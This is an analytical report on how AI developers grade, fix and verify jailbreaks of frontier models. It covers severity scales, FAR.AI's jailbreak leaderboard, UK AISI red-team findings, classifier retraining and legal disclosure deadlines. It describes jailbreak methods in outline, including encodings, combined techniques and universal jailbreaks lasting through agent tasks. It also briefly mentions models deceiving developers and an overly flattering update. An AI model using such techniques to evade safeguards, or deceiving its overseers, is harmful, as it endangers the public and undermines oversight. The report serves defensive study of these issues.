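The zeros and top scores follow from Anthropic's definitions, but the 2 and the 1 are judgments that another grader might reasonably dispute. One of Anthropic's own examples closely matches the posted prompt. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that the company gave CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a textbook example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases.

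If the second finder had told only the developer, the discoverability score would have been 0 and the total lower, even though the prompt would be just as powerful if an attacker had it. The developer would have to grade the jailbreak again as soon as someone leaked it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal and other scales

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. These criteria closely resemble the first three axes of the CJS scale, so the two systems should agree on many cases.

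The more important change may be who is behind the scale. The CJS scale is Anthropic's draft, written with its partners. The Forum brings together direct competitors. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists announcements involving Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joining in 2024. If those companies all adopted the same scale, a finder who jailbroke several of their models could expect comparable grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave called for this kind of cooperation in August. But the Forum is an industry body, and its members would still be grading their own products.

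Some organisations outside the big developers already score jailbreaks. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI flaws, built the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), which is also modelled on CVSS. According to 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion*, the company uses it to grade hundreds of submissions a month. According to its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score depends partly on a jailbreak's "blast radius", meaning how many models and vendors it affects. The score also depends on how easily someone can redirect the technique to a different goal, which is close to breadth on the CJS scale.

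The two scales can give very different ratings to a jailbreak that works on ten companies' models. Under JEF, each additional model makes the jailbreak more serious. The CJS scale has no axis for the number of models, and if an attacker could already get the same help from the other nine, the capability gain on the tenth looks small. JEF is better suited to a coordinator deciding whom to warn, and the CJS scale to a single developer assessing how much its own model adds to the danger.

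CNAS proposed a different set of four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality resembles breadth, unlocks measures how dangerous the output is, and diffusion measures how many people can get the jailbreak or reproduce it. Depth, which has no direct equivalent on the CJS scale, covers whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. This can matter a lot because an attacker may need the model to keep cooperating through every stage of a break-in. CNAS cites Fable 5's model card, which reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. A grader who saw only the first version could underrate the technique.

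### Companies that grade themselves

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers have a reason to grade jailbreaks too leniently. Companies like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, and admitting to a universal jailbreak damages that claim. Their rubrics are also often unpublished and different from one another, so a flaw that gets the top grade at one company may get little attention at another.

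A published scale such as CJS solves the secrecy problem because finders can see the criteria and dispute the result. The ban on lowering a provisional level also helps a little. However, the company still chooses the four scores that produce that level. The capability gain score matters most because a zero ends the process. The company picks the rival models for the comparison, their tasks and the number of attempts they get. If it tests only easy tasks, it will find that many other models can do them, and it can then score the gain at zero.

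There are still good reasons to let the developer grade a jailbreak first. It already has the model, the classifier settings and the records of how people have used the technique, so it can start at once, whereas an outside panel might take days to get access.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore suggest that finders should be able to appeal. The developer would publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and an independent expert would assess the disputed jailbreak against it. Overriding a grade would need approval from the company's leadership and would appear in published statistics. A company that repeatedly graded jailbreaks too low would then have to explain the pattern.

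CNAS would have the government do the grading. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on models across the industry and assess the risk. Unlike the developer, these agencies don't lose sales when they find a serious weakness. But the NSA was reportedly pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out, so a developer might not regard it as neutral. An appeal to an expert outside both the company and the government would be useful under this system too.

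Resilient Cyber argues that an independent standards group should own the scale, and favours OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System was at version 0.8, and its founding members come from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The article's author is also a founding member, and so has a stake in the system's success. Independent ownership would stop one company from rewriting the criteria to suit itself, but a company could still apply them leniently. A right of appeal would do more to prevent this.

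### A moving baseline

Measuring capability gain requires a baseline of what attackers can already do without the jailbreak. As other models improve, the same jailbreak adds less, and its grade goes down. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that an advanced cyber capability may later become ordinary defensive practice. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question and suggests that companies might need to agree on a common approach.

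If a baseline includes anything an attacker can get by jailbreaking another company's model, the least careful company could set the standard for the rest. FAR.AI tried to measure what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI could do this for under $300 each with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but could not do it with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. With Grok in the baseline, a new jailbreak of Fable 5 would count only for what Fable 5 can do beyond a jailbroken Grok.

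This is a reasonable way for a single company to set priorities, because fixing Fable 5 does little good if attackers can get equally good help from Grok. But if one jailbreak works on four equally capable models, each developer could cite the other three models, score its own capability gain at zero and leave the jailbreak unfixed. The public would then be worse off than if all four had fixed it.

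A shared scale could avoid this by leaving other models with the same weakness out of the baseline. The baseline would be what an attacker could still do if every affected developer fixed the jailbreak. It could include ordinary scanners, public exploit tools and models that will do the task without a bypass. Graders should also date each grade, because a jailbreak graded CJS-3 in January may no longer deserve that level by July, and a developer that relies on an old comparison may be working on the wrong problem.

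### Adding up unlike scores

Two jailbreaks can both total 4 and get the same provisional level, even though few security teams would treat them as the same problem. One might score 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes because it gives an expert-level attack on one target, takes enormous effort to use and is secret. The other might score 1 on every axis because it is slightly helpful, slightly broad, fairly hard to use and not widely known.

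Adding the scores lets a high score on one axis offset a low score on another, even though being very easy to find doesn't make a technique's output more harmful. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes the related criticism that many AI studies treat a model's success at a task as direct evidence of risk, whereas a risk assessment should normally identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur and work out the consequences. The CJS scale improves on this because it accounts for how attackers would get and use a technique, but its axes don't estimate how many attackers will do so.

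Security teams have had similar trouble with CVSS. According to Resilient Cyber, its base score ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, whether attackers can reach the affected system and how much the system matters to its owner. The article cites research that found ranking flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random. CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for US federal agencies with a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

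How serious a jailbreak is also depends on where the model is running. Resilient Cyber compares a customer service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live computer systems. The same technique is far more dangerous against the agent, but the CJS scale gives the jailbreak one grade. Companies that deploy the model would have to adjust the grade for their own situation, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

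The draft has some protection against misleading totals. A score of zero for capability gain overrides the other scores, so a famous prompt that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high level. Graders can also raise a level when the total seems too low, but they can't lower one when the total seems too high. This may waste engineers' time, but it makes it harder for a company to avoid a fix by arguing that a jailbreak is less serious. Publishing all four scores alongside the level would help readers tell the secret expert-level attack from the mild trick. For a hosted model, usage records can show the developer whether anyone is already using a technique.

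### Why biology needs its own scale

A grader can often measure capability gain in cybersecurity by giving other models the same code and seeing what they find. This is much harder in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's classification of biological safety tests divides making a biological threat into ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification. Several of these steps involve getting materials or doing laboratory work. Two models may give answers that look equally detailed, but only one may help a person get past an experiment that keeps failing.

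Researchers can measure that difference with a controlled study. They give one group access to the model and another group existing tools such as internet search, then compare how well each does the task, on a computer or in a laboratory. A company can't run a study like this for every jailbreak report and still respond quickly.

The other axes would also need new definitions. A cyber jailbreak scores 0 for breadth if it works on only a single vulnerability, but a narrow jailbreak in biology could be very serious if it supplied the one step a group couldn't complete. A high score for ease of weaponization would be misleading if it meant only that the prompt worked the first time, because the attacker might still face months of physical work.

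*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests recording which bottleneck a model removes or weakens, which physical constraints remain, and how the model changes an attack's speed, scale, reliability, concealment and required expertise. These criteria would suit a biological scale better than a count of targets would, but they are harder to turn into a number. CSIS also warns against treating surface-level scores as complete measures of real-world risk.

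Anthropic's proposed scale covers only cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on rubrics for other catastrophic risks, and mention that a biological rubric could draw on BioTIER, an existing standard. Until developers share a biological rubric, someone who finds a biological jailbreak has to rely on each company's private judgment of how dangerous the model's answers are.

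## Making the fix and checking that it works

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. The quickest measures are the easiest to get around, while more lasting ones take weeks and can make the model worse at legitimate work. A serious jailbreak may need several measures in turn.

### Repairs, from fastest to slowest

The quickest response is to ban the people who use the jailbreak. Once staff have the reported prompt, they can search recent conversations for it and close accounts within hours. OpenAI can also take milder steps, such as watching an account more closely or blocking only its access to advanced help with biology or hacking. A ban stops one attacker but leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else. Staff can also ban the wrong person, since a security researcher's requests often look like an attacker's, and OpenAI admits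 that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool". If the account belongs to a business with thousands of users, a ban cuts them all off. OpenAI lets such businesses attach a user identifier to each request so that it can act against one person instead.

A developer can also block the known prompt with a filter that matches its wording or a telltale pattern. An engineer can write such a filter in hours. It stops people who copy the prompt from social media, but not people who reword it. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted publicly shared jailbreaks for *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of model safeguards, because they expected companies to have already blocked the well-known versions. A narrow filter does little harm to ordinary users, but a broad one can do a lot. For example, blocking all text in Base64, a common way of encoding data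 as letters and digits, would remove one disguise but also get in the way of programmers who use it every day.

Retraining a classifier takes days to weeks. The developer starts with a few examples of the jailbreak and has a language model write hundreds of variants that use the same trick for different harmful aims. The developer then adds harmless requests, so that the classifier learns what to let through, and trains it on the whole set. The new classifier can catch rewordings that a filter would miss, but it may also block innocent requests that resemble the attack. Anthropic had its new classifier for Fable 5 ready within 18 days of the shutdown. OpenAI gave four private testing organisations access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June, and reports that it had mitigated everything they found by the launch, a little over a month later.

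A developer can send requests flagged by a classifier to a weaker model instead of refusing them. This is quick to switch on, but it only works on requests the classifier catches. Anthropic passes blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8 automatically, while OpenAI lets users retry on a less capable model. This fallback doesn't make jailbreaks harder to find, but it makes false alarms less disruptive for users, so the developer can use a stricter classifier. The user gets a worse answer, and an attacker may get one too, so the fallback is safe only if the weaker model adds little to what attackers can already do.

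Retraining the model is the slowest fix because the company has to prepare new training data and then repeat its safety and capability tests. The improvement therefore often arrives with the next model. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests, while GPT-6 Astra, which followed about two months later, refused 91.5%.

Retraining can also make a model less safe. On OpenAI's tests of the most severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered safely 94.3% of the time, down slightly from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It also became more useful to biologists, handling 98.9% of harmless biology requests without refusing needlessly, up from 91.7%. These results are for the model without the classifiers around it.

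### The safety margin and its cost

A classifier in effect places each request somewhere between clearly harmless and clearly harmful, and the developer chooses where blocking starts. Harmless and harmful requests overlap, because an attacker and a defender may ask the same question about the same bug. Anthropic adds a safety margin by starting to block nearer the harmless end, so a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get an answer. An attacker then needs more than a slight disguise to reach the material Anthropic most wants to protect.

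This protection also blocks some legitimate requests. Suppose a model receives 10 million harmless requests a day and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, or 50,000. If a fix raises that rate to 1%, 50,000 more harmless requests fail every day. Suppose also that the model receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, and that the fix catches 990 of them instead of 950. The developer then blocks 1,250 more harmless requests for each of the 40 additional harmful ones it stops. That may be worthwhile if the 40 were about biological weapons, but it isn't if they were about bugs that any scanner could find.

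Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests its new Fable 5 classifier blocks. OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and concedes that this inconveniences ordinary users. Even so, OpenAI's monitoring system caught only 80.6% of the cases in a deliberately difficult set of cyber tests, compared with 94.8% in biology.

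A developer can widen the classifier's margin, which blocks more attacks but also more harmless work, or train a classifier that is better at telling them apart, which can catch more attacks without blocking more harmless work. To find out which it has done, it needs to measure the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless requests blocked, before and after the fix.

### What a 99% success rate means

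In the earlier illustration, where a fix blocks 99% of independent attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who repeats a prompt that the classifier reliably recognises will keep failing, while one who learns from each failure can do better than these odds. Monitoring matters even more, because the attacker has to make all 100 attempts without losing the account. If each blocked attempt carries a 10% chance of a ban, an attacker with one account has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 62%. Bans therefore help most when new accounts are hard to get, such as when the company checks identities.

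The length of the attacker's task also matters. OpenAI argues that meaningful help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If a jailbreak gets past the safeguards 90% of the time at each step, and a single block ends the job, the chance of completing 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. OpenAI therefore worries more about universal jailbreaks that keep working throughout a long task than about tricks that work once. This reasoning doesn't apply when a single answer is enough to do serious harm.

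### Early experiments on rapid repair

Some of the best evidence against Google's argument that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort comes from experiments on models that are now old. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) put a classifier in front of three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and attacked them with six known jailbreak techniques. They then gave the defence one successful example of each technique and had another language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each example.

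Retraining the classifier on these imitations cut the success rate of the same techniques by a factor of more than 240. The researchers also tested variants that the classifier hadn't seen, such as hiding requests in Morse code instead of a simple cipher. The success rate of these variants fell by a factor of more than 15.

When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across both sets of tests, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations. They also tried filters that searched for patterns in the text. These worked well on the original techniques but lost much more of their effectiveness on the variants than the classifier did, which is a good reason to treat a prompt filter as a stopgap.

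The retrained classifier refused only slightly more ordinary requests than before. The test may slightly understate the increase, because the researchers drew harmless requests for both training and testing from the same collection. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how a company retrains its classifiers might design jailbreaks to exploit the method. Rapid repair works only if the company notices the jailbreak before someone uses it to do serious damage.

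Developers have since built much of this into their operations. OpenAI has a rapid response team and keeps running automated attacks on its models after release. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest current safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed these defences with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed them with ChatGPT Agent that July.

### How long it takes to break a model

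If repairs work, models should become harder to break over time. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. UK AISI attributes the increase partly to companies finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly.

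Progress has been uneven. Davies reported in December 2025 that his team broke some companies' latest models in about 30 minutes, while others took about five hours. Cyber safeguards have been weaker than biological ones, but by spring 2026 they could also hold up for hours. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

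Six or seven hours is an obstacle for an amateur, who would probably need far longer than UK AISI's experts, but it is less than a day's work for a skilled attacker.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI measures robustness in money instead of time. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. An attacker can combine these techniques in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker put together.

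They tried each combination to get answers to harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they began with eight requests per area and dropped any combination that failed on more than half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 more requests, and those that passed again on the full set of 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

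| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. But these limitations are far too small to explain the gap between the models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already use defences against these classes. The developers of Grok and Gemini could therefore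 fix a lot without waiting for new research.

The two zeros are weaker evidence. Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks and left out methods that revise the prompt based on the model's responses, although these can work better against the strongest safeguards. They also tested the models only in chat, not as agents carrying out long tasks.

### How OpenAI handled reported universal jailbreaks

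Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much those omissions matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in mid-July, but UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch that month. UK AISI's testers often needed only hours, and some of the jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. The testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live results from its classifiers. They could also adapt their attacks as they went.

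UK AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked again. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each specific jailbreak, but UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI published fuller figures for a universal jailbreak that its own automated search had found, using more than 700,000 hours of processor time. On CyberGym, a large set of hacking tasks, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and blocking switched off, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added further mitigations. This is strong evidence that OpenAI fixed that one attack, but OpenAI gave no such figure for variants of it.

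### Why perfect resistance is out of reach

No company can test every possible prompt, which is one obstacle to a final fix. FAR.AI could test only a tiny sample of the combinations of its 67 techniques, and attackers can also reword each one. According to the NIST scientist's proof, no finite set of guardrails can stop every jailbreak.

Jailbreaks are also hard to fix because the model has to stay useful, so it can't simply refuse everything. It has to handle unusual languages, odd file formats and legitimate questions about dangerous subjects, and attackers can exploit all of these. UK AISI points out that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands an encoding that the weaker model monitoring it can't read.

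Attackers also improve. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks, and he thought the field was "a long way from cracking it".

Repair is still useful, because forcing attackers to spend seven hours instead of 10 minutes deters some of them and gives monitoring more chances to catch the rest. UK AISI also describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it easily. Safeguards can lengthen that period even if they eventually fail. But no repair could have made the guardrails impossible to bypass, as officials reportedly wanted in June.

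### Blocking work that defenders need

Some requests are hard to block because defenders make them too. Katie Moussouris raised this objection to any fix for Amazon's technique, and she raised it again once the new classifier was in place.

Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* complains that Fable 5 now hands some routine coding and debugging to a weaker model. It says most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can use foreign and open-weight models that American restrictions don't reach. It argues that companies should drop only the guardrails most likely to hinder defenders and drive up computing costs.

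Anthropic accepts that finding vulnerabilities generally helps defenders more than attackers, and it doesn't try to block all such work. But attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or by studying a patch, so Fable 5's classifiers block automated exploit writing. They are also meant to block searches for very complex vulnerabilities that usually only top experts can find. If Fable 5 could reliably find vulnerabilities that no other model can, one jailbreak could give an attacker a supply of unpatched ones.

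How much a block matters depends on how much better the strong model is than its replacement. If Opus 4.8 can do the job as well as Fable 5, a defender loses little when the request is sent there, but an attacker is barely hindered either. According to Anthropic's own tests, this was true of the tasks in Amazon's report, so that block is hard to justify on security grounds. If Fable 5 is much better at a task, the block deprives both attackers and defenders of valuable help. The case for it is then much stronger, provided that defenders can get the same help another way.

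Access programmes can provide that help, but they differ in how many people they reach. OpenAI lets both individuals and organisations verify their identity and apply for more capable defensive tools. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected partners. If a small hospital's security team could get vetted access within a day, Moussouris's objection would be much weaker.

### Checking the fix

The first check is to run the original jailbreak again. The tester should confirm that it still works on the old safeguards, because otherwise a failure on the new ones may only mean that the tester set it up wrongly. The finder is well placed to do this, because a written report can leave out a detail the technique depends on. The test should also use the product that customers get. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* reports that a configuration problem kept UK AISI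 from verifying OpenAI's patch for a jailbreak the institute had found.

A few failed attempts to reproduce a jailbreak are weak evidence that it has been fixed. If the jailbreak still works 1% of the time, there is about a 37% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 attempts. A company that reports a 0% success rate should also report how many attempts it made.

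The tester then needs variants, including some that the developer did not use in training. Peng and colleagues' experiments are a good model because they tested the two kinds separately. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its Fable 5 classifier covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other ways of making the same request. Someone should also run a large set of harmless requests through the old and new safeguards to see what the fix has broken.

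Mistakes in grading can make a fix look better than it is. Testing at this scale usually relies on software to judge whether each answer was harmful. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human judgments on 600 answers, the graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts. In a retest, missed jailbreaks could lead a company to declare a jailbreak fixed when it still works, so people should read a sample of the answers that the software passed as safe.

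An independent tester is useful because the developer wants to close the case and the finder may want credit for a serious discovery. CAISI tested both the old and new versions of Fable 5's safeguards, but without published figures, outsiders can't tell how much the new classifier improved the safeguards. FAR.AI offers an unredacted version of its report to governments, developers and established security researchers, who can examine the successful attacks without making them public.

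The developer has to continue the checks when it releases a new model, because some safeguards don't carry over automatically. For example, OpenAI has to train separate classifiers to monitor each model's internal activity, because the patterns differ between models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks found in earlier testing, which software engineers call regression testing. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each discovered jailbreak into a reusable template, so that later tests cover the technique and not just one prompt.

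A new version can also improve in one area and get no better, or get worse, in others. Ten of FAR.AI's expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

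## Deadlines: how fast a developer must respond

Anthropic took 18 days to announce a new classifier for Fable 5, after officials had reportedly given it 90 minutes to take the model down. No published pledge or law set a number of days for the fix. This field has many deadlines, but most are for reporting a problem.

### Four clocks

People who disagree about whether a company was slow may be timing different things. The acknowledgement clock measures how long the finder waits for a reply. The notification clock is the time a developer has to tell a regulator or another public authority. The mitigation clock stops when the developer has reduced the possible harm, and the fix clock stops when the jailbreak rarely works. A company with no duty to notify a regulator could reply within an hour, block the topic by evening and still need three weeks to fix the jailbreak.

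Four laws matter most for these deadlines. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission (2025) published a code of practice that sets these deadlines in days. Companies can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, is not yet in force. Its amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and hardware products. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, but most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day (2026).

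| Rule | Clock | What starts it | How long it runs | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge for the most severe jailbreaks | Mitigation | Anthropic confirms the severity | Work begins immediately | Nobody outside the company |
| Anthropic's pledge to the US government | Notification | Someone identifies a significant jailbreak | "Quickly" | The Commerce Department, which could reimpose export controls |
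| Anthropic's security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks | Acknowledgement | A report arrives | Three business days | Nobody outside the company |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak programmes | Acknowledgement and fix | A report arrives | No stated limit | Nobody outside the companies |
| Custom in software security | Fix, indirectly | The finder reports the flaw | Commonly 90 days | The finder, by publishing |
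| EU code, serious incidents | Notification | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU code, weakened safety case | Notification | The developer approves an updated risk report | Five business days | The AI Office |
| SB 53 | Notification | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's attorney general |
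| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Notification | The developer has good reason to believe there has been a critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New York's attorney general |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Notification | The manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details | National authorities |
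| Cyber Resilience Act, repairs, from December 2027 | Fix | The manufacturer learns of a flaw | "Without delay" | National authorities |

### What developers promise

Anthropic promises to mitigate the most severe jailbreaks immediately, but only after it has confirmed their severity, and it set no time limit for confirming it. Its example involves an attack already under way, so it's unclear whether the promise covers an equally powerful jailbreak that nobody has misused. The planned round-the-clock monitoring should at least keep a serious report from going unread over a weekend.

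Anthropic set no response times for the levels of its draft severity scale. Graders can raise a jailbreak's level if no mitigation is likely soon, so the most urgent cases could include some that Anthropic can't mitigate quickly. In those cases, restricting the model might be the only fast measure.

Other developers have described their capabilities more than their commitments. In a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI reported that it could quickly roll back a model worldwide to an earlier version or switch off some of its functions. It had used this ability to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. It also reported having on-call staff and thresholds for escalating a problem. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it could roll back a model within 12 hours and had a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies.

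Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version resists the jailbreak or is too weak to be dangerous. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information with governments about a model that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but gave no time limit. The survey found no framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. The survey predates the Fable 5 shutdown, and Anthropic has since promised more.

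### The 90-day custom

In software security, someone who finds a flaw commonly agrees not to disclose it publicly for up to 90 days. This agreement doesn't oblige the vendor to fix the flaw, but a vendor that expects publication on a known date has a strong reason to fix it before then.

The threat of publication works less well for jailbreaks. A finder who signs a non-disclosure agreement may have no right to publish, and a responsible finder may not want to release a working technique for making weapons. A company could also wait out a 90-day embargo, because most people may have stopped using the affected model by the time it ends. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol.

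AI is straining the custom in ordinary software too. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) describes handling reports for large open-source projects with a maximum embargo of 90 days. He writes that the projects' processes are "bursting at the seams" because of the number of reports, and that trying to handle them all privately leads to accidental early disclosures. One option he considers is publishing reports on receipt so that more volunteers can help with repairs. This is one coordinator's experience, and publishing on receipt would suit hosted AI models badly because volunteers can't retrain a company's classifier.

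The EU code sets a shorter limit for independent evaluators, whom companies must give free access to their models. A company may not delay or block these evaluators' publications for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding. The evaluators must follow the company's published disclosure procedure. The company can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. It could often use that exception for an unfixed universal jailbreak, but would find it harder to justify suppressing a general statement that someone had broken the safeguards.

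### When a jailbreak counts as an incident

A jailbreak that has harmed nobody, such as one a researcher finds in a test and reports, is generally not a reportable incident. According to Latham & Watkins, a serious incident under the AI Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

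The code uses the term "near miss" for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If a criminal used a jailbreak to plan an attack on a water company and the police stopped it, that would clearly be a near miss. It is less clear whether a test in which the jailbreak works would count.

Either way, a serious jailbreak can start a different process under the code. Each developer must give the AI Office a report explaining why its model's risks are acceptable. If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, it must reassess the risks, update the report and add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could easily undermine the explanation, even if nobody had misused it. This is the closest the code comes to requiring a fix for a jailbreak that has caused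 no harm, but the developer only has to finish the update in "a reasonable amount of time". According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the code, its lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would come under these rules. The timetable in Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce them.

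California's threshold is much higher. According to AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" can be harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without "meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which a criminal uses a jailbroken model as a skilled assistant and directs every step may therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

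One kind of critical safety incident requires no injury or damage, but it covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe, not a person who tricks the model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost identical definitions, so its shorter deadline would not apply to many more jailbreaks.

Neither state law sets a deadline for fixing a jailbreak, but both require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In New York, a developer that violates its framework or fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

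### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers jailbreaks

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software products and their "remote data processing solutions", as quoted by cyberresilienceact.eu. A chatbot that people use only through a website is probably outside the Act. A desktop app that can't work without its developer's own hosted model is more likely to be covered, together with the model. If another company builds the app using a general-purpose online service it buys, that service normally doesn't count as part of the product's remote processing, according to Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a software vendor's summary of draft guidance. But the company building the app still has duties. The law firm CMS says any business that builds an AI model into a product and sells that product under its own name is a manufacturer under the Act. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide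 annual turnover.

It's also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the Act. The definition quoted by Springlex (2024) covers any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems to include some cyber jailbreaks but to fit biological ones poorly. According to *Glossary*, a reference page on the Act, the 24-hour deadline applies only when a malicious actor is using the flaw to breach the security of users or other people. A private report from a researcher would not start it.

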